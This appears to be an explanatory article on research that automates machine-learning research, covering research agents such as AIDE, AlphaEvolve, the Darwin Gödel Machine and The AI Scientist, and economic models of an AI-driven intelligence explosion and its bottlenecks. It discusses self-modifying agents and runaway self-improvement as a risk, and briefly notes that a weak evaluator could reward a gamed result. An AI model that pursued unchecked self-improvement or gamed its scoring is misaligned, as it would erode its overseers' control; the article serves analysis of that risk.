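# Research on automating machine-learning research: is it the most dangerous kind of capabilities work?

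## What is research on automating machine-learning research, and what is in dispute?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn skills from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research on automating machine-learning research, or automation research for short, aims to make AI systems better at doing this research themselves, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. It is part of capabilities research, which covers all work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Some researchers and policy writers think it may be the most dangerous part, because the systems it produces speed up the development of their successors. Others doubt that it is distinct from ordinary AI progress.

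### How a machine-learning advance is made

A typical small project might try to reduce the computation that attention requires. Attention is the operation that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses to relate each word of a text to the others. It takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every word with every other. The project starts with the idea that a sparse version, which makes only some of those comparisons, might need less computation and perform almost as well. The researcher then writes code to swap the new operation into an existing model, and runs an experiment by training the model a little further and testing it. In the analysis, the researcher checks whether the score held up and, if it fell, whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug. If the gain persists in larger models, a company may build the change into the long and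 expensive training run that produces its next model.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about almost exactly this project, as a task that an AI system might one day do alone. One of them, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, thought that a system able to do this would take over 60% of the work. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Yet the researchers described their work similarly, as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which ideas come fairly quickly and coding and debugging take up most of the time, even for senior people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so automation has gone furthest in the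 slow part of the loop.

The large training run at the end needs a great deal of compute, meaning computing hardware and the calculation it can perform. A run for one of the most advanced models can take three months or more. Small experiments also need compute, and they are an imperfect guide to large ones. One researcher told Owen about training methods that had never worked on small models and then worked on big ones.

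Companies tend to divide this work between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes both jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, look for bugs and build datasets. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a first attempt to list everything that researchers at these companies do, and it has more than sixty tasks in six categories.

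### The kinds of automation research

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To have it carry out a whole project, developers add software called a scaffold, which prompts the model, gives it tools such as a code editor, stores its notes and decides which of several attempts to continue. A model with a scaffold that carries out several steps of a project in sequence is called a research agent. Much automation research builds better scaffolds without changing the model. This costs far less than training a model, so university groups and small companies can do it.

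Other work changes the model itself, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Machine-learning research suits this method unusually well because many of its results are numbers, such as the speed of a training run. Developers need a large supply of tasks that can be scored automatically, and AI systems can help make them. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such training environments, far more than he could have written himself.

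Some agents rewrite their own code. A scaffold is a program, so an agent that can edit programs can edit its own scaffold. The agent proposes a change to itself, the changed version attempts a set of test problems, and the change stays if the score goes up. This comes closer than any other automation research to the popular picture of a self-improving machine, though the underlying language model typically stays fixed.

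Finally, researchers build tests of research skill. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, made RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems. METR's staff acknowledge that the problems are smaller than real research, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. Toner and colleagues rank the skills worth testing in four levels: engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. They knew of no tests for the top two levels, although full automation would require both. Tests give warning of what is coming, but a developer can also use automatically scored research tasks to train models by reinforcement learning.

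### Using AI in research and making AI a better researcher

AI research automation is the process by which AI systems take over parts of AI research and development from people. Automation research is work that aims to push that process further. Every researcher who hands a task to an AI system contributes a little to the process, but their project may have nothing to do with automation. A researcher who asks a chatbot to fix a script, for example, is using AI as a tool, as a chemist or an accountant might.

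Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far it has been automated. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists a person who drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Automation research tries to move tasks towards 4 and 5.

Inside AI companies, automation research is hard to separate from ordinary tool-building. Toner and colleagues observe that model developers know AI research better than any other kind of work, so they naturally develop and test new models in ways that suit it. A company that only wants a better coding assistant for its own staff can end up doing automation research without ever setting up a project by that name. Some observers find this unremarkable and compare it to the arrival of digital spreadsheets.

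Similar confusion surrounds recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes how companies differ over the term. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models. The computer scientist John Thickstun says in the article that, by this definition, it has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously, which nobody has shown in public. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

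### From Good's argument to the laboratories' plans

The idea of machines improving machines is much older than the systems that attempt it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument leaves open how large or fast the explosion would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, approached that question by asking how much more intelligence a system gains when it invests the intelligence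 it has in improving itself. Practical work began with a narrower task. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers automated part of model design with neural architecture search, in which a program picks a neural network's layout from options that people have specified. According to a timeline in AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation*, FunSearch followed in December 2023, with a language model that wrote code and a program that scored it, and The AI Scientist in August 2024, which linked ideas, experiments and finished manuscripts. Laboratories now openly aim to automate the whole research process. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", and its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

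Good's machine is better than people at everything, including design. Automation research targets that one skill directly, and a system could conceivably become very good at it while remaining mediocre at other things. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought it self-evident that an AI system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data and its own trial and error, so large effects outside AI companies would lag behind automation inside them.

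### Ranking research by danger

Ranking kinds of research by danger is useful only if it affects what people should work on. The usual basis for thinking it does is differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He reasoned that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and lucrative. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order, so he argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies' hazards. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and sensors before weapons.

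In AI, the protective work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to check that they do. Capabilities research has large benefits, but it also brings closer the systems that alignment research has to be ready for. On this view, the worst kind of capabilities research is the kind that most shortens the time alignment researchers have left, relative to the work they still have to do.

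Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through Bostrom's passage line by line and finds that well-informed people disagree about which technologies count as protective. A shield against nuclear missiles, for example, defends a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Nielsen asks whether the category is defined well enough to be useful and comes to no firm answer. He urges caution in applying it, with regular re-evaluation from several independent sources, and wants to look for other categories that might work better. His most telling example is AI itself. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies especially worth promoting, since it could help against other dangers such as runaway nanotechnology. The present worry about AI draws on the work of both Bostrom and Good, and Good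 had also favored building such AI early. His paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

### The claim in dispute

Suppose AI ability could be measured on a single scale, and the field gained 10 points a year. A training method that added 5 points once would put the field half a year ahead, and ten years later it would still be half a year ahead. A research tool that sped up progress from 10 points a year to 15 would also put the field 5 points ahead after one year, but after ten years the lead would be 50 points. If the tool were itself an AI system that improved as the field advanced, the yearly gain would keep growing and the lead would widen even faster.

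The disputed claim is that research on automating machine-learning research is the most dangerous kind of capabilities research. The argument is that most capabilities research, like the training method, improves what AI can do, while automation research, like the self-improving tool, makes AI improve faster.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, puts the first half of it into a formula. Let C be the ability of AI systems to do AI research. If those systems do the research, and their output is roughly proportional to C, then

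dC/dt = kC, and so C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ,

where C₀ is the ability at the start and k a constant. Ability then doubles at fixed intervals. An exponential curve on its own settles nothing, since AI progress already looks exponential, and Lermen takes up this objection himself. Compute has long grown that way. He locates the novelty in the source of the growth: more hardware does not make human researchers any smarter or faster, whereas an improved research agent does the next round of research. He says that this "differs in kind" from the progress seen so far, and he grants that the formula assumes away shortages of data, hardware, experiment time and good ideas.

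Chan and colleagues put the point more carefully, in a form that is easier to defend. They note that feedback loops are not new in technology, since better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI may differ because the current generation would do more of the work of producing the next. The difference is one of degree, though possibly a very large one. Almost any advance in AI raises the rate of progress a little, because researchers use the improved models. The claim therefore holds only if automation research raises it much more than other work does.

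The claim that this research is the most dangerous kind also assumes that faster AI progress is worse. Toner and colleagues give two reasons it could be, on which their workshop's participants largely agreed: people understand and control less of a research process they no longer carry out, and everyone has less time to notice and respond to its results. Concern about automated AI research is widespread. METR (2025) reports that AI developers treat it as a key capability to monitor. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act as documents that single it out. In one set of interviews, 20 of 25 leading researchers placed it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But these concerns are about AI research becoming automated, whatever the cause. Someone can share them and still doubt that research on automation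 is the main cause, if general progress in AI would lead to it anyway.

The first main reply, which stems from that doubt, is that research skill cannot be separated from general ability, so any work on better coding or reasoning also speeds up AI research. Another reply is that bottlenecks will still limit progress. The five company researchers interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* expected that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, even if AI systems did all the thinking. OpenAI argues that alignment needs the same systems, because an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

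## How do AI research agents work, and what have they produced?

Research agents differ mainly in how much of a project people give them and how they check whether an attempt worked. In the simplest designs, a person sets the goal and writes a program that scores each attempt, and the agent looks for code that scores higher. More ambitious agents rewrite their own scaffolds, or choose a research question and write a paper about it. The simplest designs have produced the most useful results so far.

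### Searching for a better program

AIDE, an agent from the start-up Weco AI, shows the basic method. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as an optimization problem. Let S be the set of all programs that might do a job, and let h be a function that runs a program and returns a score. The agent looks for

s* = arg max h(s), over all s in S,

which is the program with the highest score. It cannot try them all, so it builds a tree in which each node is a script with its score and each branch is an attempt to improve on an earlier script.

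AIDE uses fixed rules to choose the language model's next task. It first prompts the model for several different drafts. If a script crashes, AIDE gives the model the error message and prompts it for a repair, up to a set number of times. Otherwise, it takes the best working script so far and prompts the model for a single change, so that any difference in the score must come from that change. The model gets a short summary of earlier attempts because the full history would eventually become too long for its prompt.

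Suppose an agent's job is to speed up a script that trains a small language model in 600 seconds. A person supplies the script and an evaluator, which runs any new script, checks that the trained model still predicts unseen text as well as the original did, and returns the time taken. The agent first proposes processing more text in each training step, but the script crashes because the computer runs out of memory. Given the error message, the agent reduces the amount of text, and the run finishes in 540 seconds. This script becomes the new starting point. Next the agent tries less precise arithmetic, which cuts the time to 400 seconds, but the trained model fails the quality check and the evaluator rejects the script. The agent goes back to the 540-second version and changes the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network after each step. Training now needs fewer steps and takes 450 seconds.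 After hundreds of rounds, the agent returns the fastest script that passed.

A search like this usually builds on the current best script, so it can miss a change that helps only in combination with another. This weakness appeared in 2024, when METR ran AIDE on the seven research-engineering problems of RE-Bench. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE, using OpenAI's model o1-preview, did better on average than human experts within six hours because it could try many more versions. The experts caught up when given more time. AIDE's best result was on a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one operation on a chip. Its solution was faster than any that nine experts produced in 64 hours. AIDE did worse on large codebases and on problems where a single improvement took several steps, and on one of these it kept repeating small patches.

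The scaffold contributed a lot to these results. MLE-bench, a test from OpenAI, consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. On its easier competitions, o1-preview reached medal level 7.6% of the time by itself and 36.4% of the time with AIDE. Better models and scaffolds have since raised the best score on the full set from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026, according to Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

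AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar search to much harder problems. The user provides a starting program, an evaluator and a description of the problem. AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, and in each round it puts some of the better ones into a prompt and asks Google's Gemini models to modify them. The evaluator runs the results, and only correct programs with high scores join the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also preserves variety among the programs, for example in their length and complexity. This makes the search less likely to commit to one approach too early.

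Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results from the company's own systems. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one kernel in Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating its running time would have cut the total by only around 5%. This is still a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

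A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing cache, a chip's fast temporary memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. All these figures come from Google, which sells the product, and for the engineering work it reports the successes but not the number of attempts.

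People still do much of the work around the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. In the example above, an evaluator without the quality check would reward a script that trains a useless model very quickly.

Anthropic gives its models a task very much like that example. They have to make a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors run as fast as possible, and the score is the average speed-up over the original code. Clark gives the results:

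| Date | Claude model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 52× |

A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. The models' progress in eleven months is striking, but a 52-fold gain is possible only because the original code leaves so much room for improvement. The gain on Gemini's training code, which Google already had strong financial reasons to tune, was 1%. The task measures one kind of engineering skill, not how much faster an AI company now works.

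### Agents that edit their own scaffold

The same kind of search can improve the agent itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will improve its performance. Such proofs aren't feasible for practical software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help.

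The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents and tells it to improve its own code. The modified copy then attempts coding problems from SWE-bench, which uses real faults from software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The system adds working copies to the archive with their scores and discards the rest. Because the archive holds more than the current best agent, a version with a mediocre score can still become the parent of a better one.

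During the search, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and on Polyglot from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold, such as better tools for editing files. The experiment is well suited to self-improvement because the agent modifies itself by writing code, and the tests measure how well it writes code. The tests do not measure whether it can choose a promising research question. The agents could not change the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive.

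Later systems loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications.

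### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist attempts a whole research project, including choosing what to study. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (2024) estimates that the first version produced papers for about $15 each.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how that version works. People supply a script that trains a small model. A language model proposes variations on the experiment, rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the scientific literature to rule out ideas too close to published work. It then plans up to five experiments and edits the script to run them. If the code fails, it can retry each experiment up to four times. It records the results in a journal, which it later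 uses to write the paper section by section. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then produces five reviews of the paper and combines them into one verdict.

The successor, from 2025, writes its own starting code. It organizes the experiments in four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one by one to see which matter. Each stage is a tree search like AIDE's, except that a language model chooses which experiment to continue based on the measurements and graphs, because an open research question has no single number to maximize. A full run takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

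The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had decided beforehand.

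This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard peer review, though the bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues reply that this selection only saved money, because without it the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others. That is a fair defense of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but it doesn't show how many poor papers the system writes for each acceptable one. Common faults included undeveloped ideas, experiments that did not correctly implement the idea, and inaccurate citations.

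The Automated Reviewer could in principle do the sorting. It agreed with the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69%, compared with 66% for humans. But it was much more lenient, accepting 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected. In an experiment with two human committees, one accepted only 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. Yamada and colleagues place some weight on the finding that newer language models produce steadily better papers, but the Automated Reviewer graded those papers, so its leniency weakens the finding.

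There is some evidence that AI research agents can produce good ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that one of The AI Scientist's more creative proposals closely resembled a study that human researchers later published independently, in more depth and with better execution. This is a single case, and Jeff Clune, who helped build the system, pointed out the resemblance.

### Research questions without a score

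Passing peer review is weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers often disagree and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a kind of model that works on tables can be monitored for changes in the character of the data it receives.

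Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credit for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, handle practical matters such as passwords, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

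Both papers failed anyway, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could exist.

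Both agents could call on an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent used up its budget too quickly, in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults.

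Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, and they plan to repeat the study with newer models. Still, the graders objected to basic choices of data and reasoning, which more time or computing power would probably not have fixed. The engineering side is not entirely solved either. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, a later model, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

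### Why a cheap, automatic score helps so much

An agent with an automatic score can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad, because it can test them quickly and discard the failures. If only one change in a hundred makes a training script faster and each test takes five minutes, an agent can run 300 tests in about a day. Its chance of finding at least one improvement is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an expert had to spend a day judging each attempt, the same search would take more than a working year. The agent would then need to judge which ideas are worth testing, as good researchers do.

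The score also helps the agent correct its mistakes as it works. A wrong belief about why a script is slow does little harm if the next run exposes it. In the studies by Kirgis and colleagues, nothing forced a correction when an agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a small dataset, and all its later work built on that conclusion. The team saw the same problem when it asked another Claude model, Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after some trial runs. Fable 5 had only the records of those runs to go on, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every change to a scaffold on a set of problems. Fable 5 made broad changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the underlying faults.

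Agents can do much worse than human developers even when their work is scored automatically. In PostTrainBench, agents take small language models that have had only their initial training and train them further to improve their scores on standard tests. The scoring is fully automatic. According to Clark, the best agents reached 25–28% in April 2026, while the versions made by the models' human developers scored 51%.

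Language models might eventually supply the missing scores for open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human graders. They suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers in their study were bad, so they could not tell whether the reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

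These limits matter more if much of AI research consists of open-ended questions. Clark thinks fairly little of it does. In his account, the field advances mostly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only occasionally through a new idea such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If he is right, agents without much creativity could still advance AI, though more slowly than creative ones, and the poor judgment that Kirgis and colleagues observed would slow the automation of AI research without stopping it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

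## How could automated AI research speed up further AI research?

Automated AI research could speed up AI progress through a feedback loop. AI systems that are better at research add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues focus on loops that run through software, meaning the algorithms, code and data behind a model. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

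Automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute for language models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On the RE-Bench research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert skill will need no more compute to run than present ones, and that OpenAI will use none of its compute to serve customers. It also doesn't account for how much these researchers could get done if they had to share the same chips for their experiments.

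### Diminishing returns

In Lermen's equation, dC/dt = kC, the research ability of AI systems grows by the same percentage every year. The systems doing the research keep getting more capable, so something must keep the growth rate from rising, probably that improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers just to keep up the same rate of progress. Lermen's equation is correct only if the AI systems' growing ability exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

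In a more general model, either effect can be stronger. Its measure of progress is software efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method achieves the same performance with half the compute. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort, Q, doubles. A is therefore proportional to Qʳ. Each doubling of A multiplies Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.

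Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. When efficiency doubles, each system needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, but twice as many researchers are working on it. Compared with the previous doubling, it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

This factor is below 1 whenever r is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take the following times:

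| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |

The middle row shows Lermen's equation. In the bottom row, AI systems still improve their successors, but each round takes longer than the last, and progress never accelerates.

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 29 months, however many doublings there are. Software efficiency would be infinite by then, so the model must fail sooner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still defends using it, because exponential growth also describes many processes well even though they eventually level off. How useful the model is depends on how much room there is before the limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research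 organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after full automation. That would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, and the twentieth would take about two days in the top row. Long before then, something other than the number of researchers would presumably set the pace.

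### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used existing estimates of how fast software has improved in each field and measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values below 1, at which the loop would die out.

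Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers) that language models use but that came from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software progressed at a constant pace.

They also measured effort using OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. If software progress is roughly threefold a year, their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Including academic research, which this measure omits and which probably grew more slowly, would raise r. The assumed rate of software progress affects r even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.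 In the same calculation, the best guess gives an r of about 2, and the interval gives a range from 0.6 to 3.4.

Chan and colleagues infer from the paper-based values that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

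The simpler formula above would give 82% instead of 76% for the same r, because Chan and colleagues use a separate parameter for how output changes with the number of people working at the same time. They set it to 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and researchers who work in parallel do tend to duplicate each other's work. Setting the parameter to 1 and keeping r the same only lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The calculation also leaves out any limits on compute or data, which could change the result much more.

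Lermen cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the opposing view, that the shortages Lermen's formula assumes away could prevent explosive growth. The value of r already accounts for the shortage of good ideas. The other shortages could stop the loop even if r were well above 1, because they limit what a larger workforce can do.

### Compute for experiments

A company that lacks the compute to run many experiments can try to compensate by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace compute indefinitely. If σ is below 1, additional researchers, however clever, eventually spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

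Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If this shift is treated as purely a response to prices, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

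Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ on the assumption that a company needs experiments close to the size of its largest models, so the relevant price is that of one such experiment. That price rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

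Under the first result, r above 1 is enough for an explosion, but under the second, ideas would have to become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu point out that human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they find implausible.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for how OpenAI split its compute spending between research and training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The value of −0.10 therefore deserves little weight, although the worry behind it is sensible.

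Small experiments are the main way around the problem. If researchers can predict a large model's behavior from a model a thousandth of its size, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some such predictions already work from very small scales, and automated researchers might find better ones. More efficient software helps less than one might expect, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also lets companies train more capable models, and experiments then have to keep up with those models.

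Epoch AI describes evidence that the benefit of an algorithmic improvement can depend heavily on scale. In one study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design, the LSTM, when researchers trained both with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the scale of recent large models makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient, though that extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. If many improvements work this way, a good part of what looks like past software progress came from growing compute, and a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that part.

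Software progress can still speed up a lot when compute is scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses one version of the economists' formula, with σ at about 0.8, to calculate that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as it is now.

Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, σ = 1, in which extra researchers always help, but help less if compute stays fixed. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI. Automation then multiplies only the remaining third, so they divide r by three. All their central estimates of r drop below 1, and even the value of 2 that follows from Epoch AI's faster rate of software progress becomes about 0.7. This is the most damaging result for the forecast of a tenfold pace, because it assumes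 only that the importance of experiments roughly matches their share of companies' budgets, not that they are irreplaceable.

Ho and Whitfill want to see experiments on the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Testing whether discoveries carry over to the largest models would take the resources of a leading company.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and human experts may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

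This would matter most if software progress is mainly progress in data, as Epoch AI thinks it may be. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which seems too large a gain to come from the modest differences between their algorithms. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can also save much of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. But imitation alone can only pass on abilities that another model already has.

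Reinforcement learning can improve AI systems further because they learn from their own attempts, and machine-learning research is well suited to it. Ho and Whitfill add that AI systems could filter data, write more varied problems and build training environments, so automated research might produce much of its own data.

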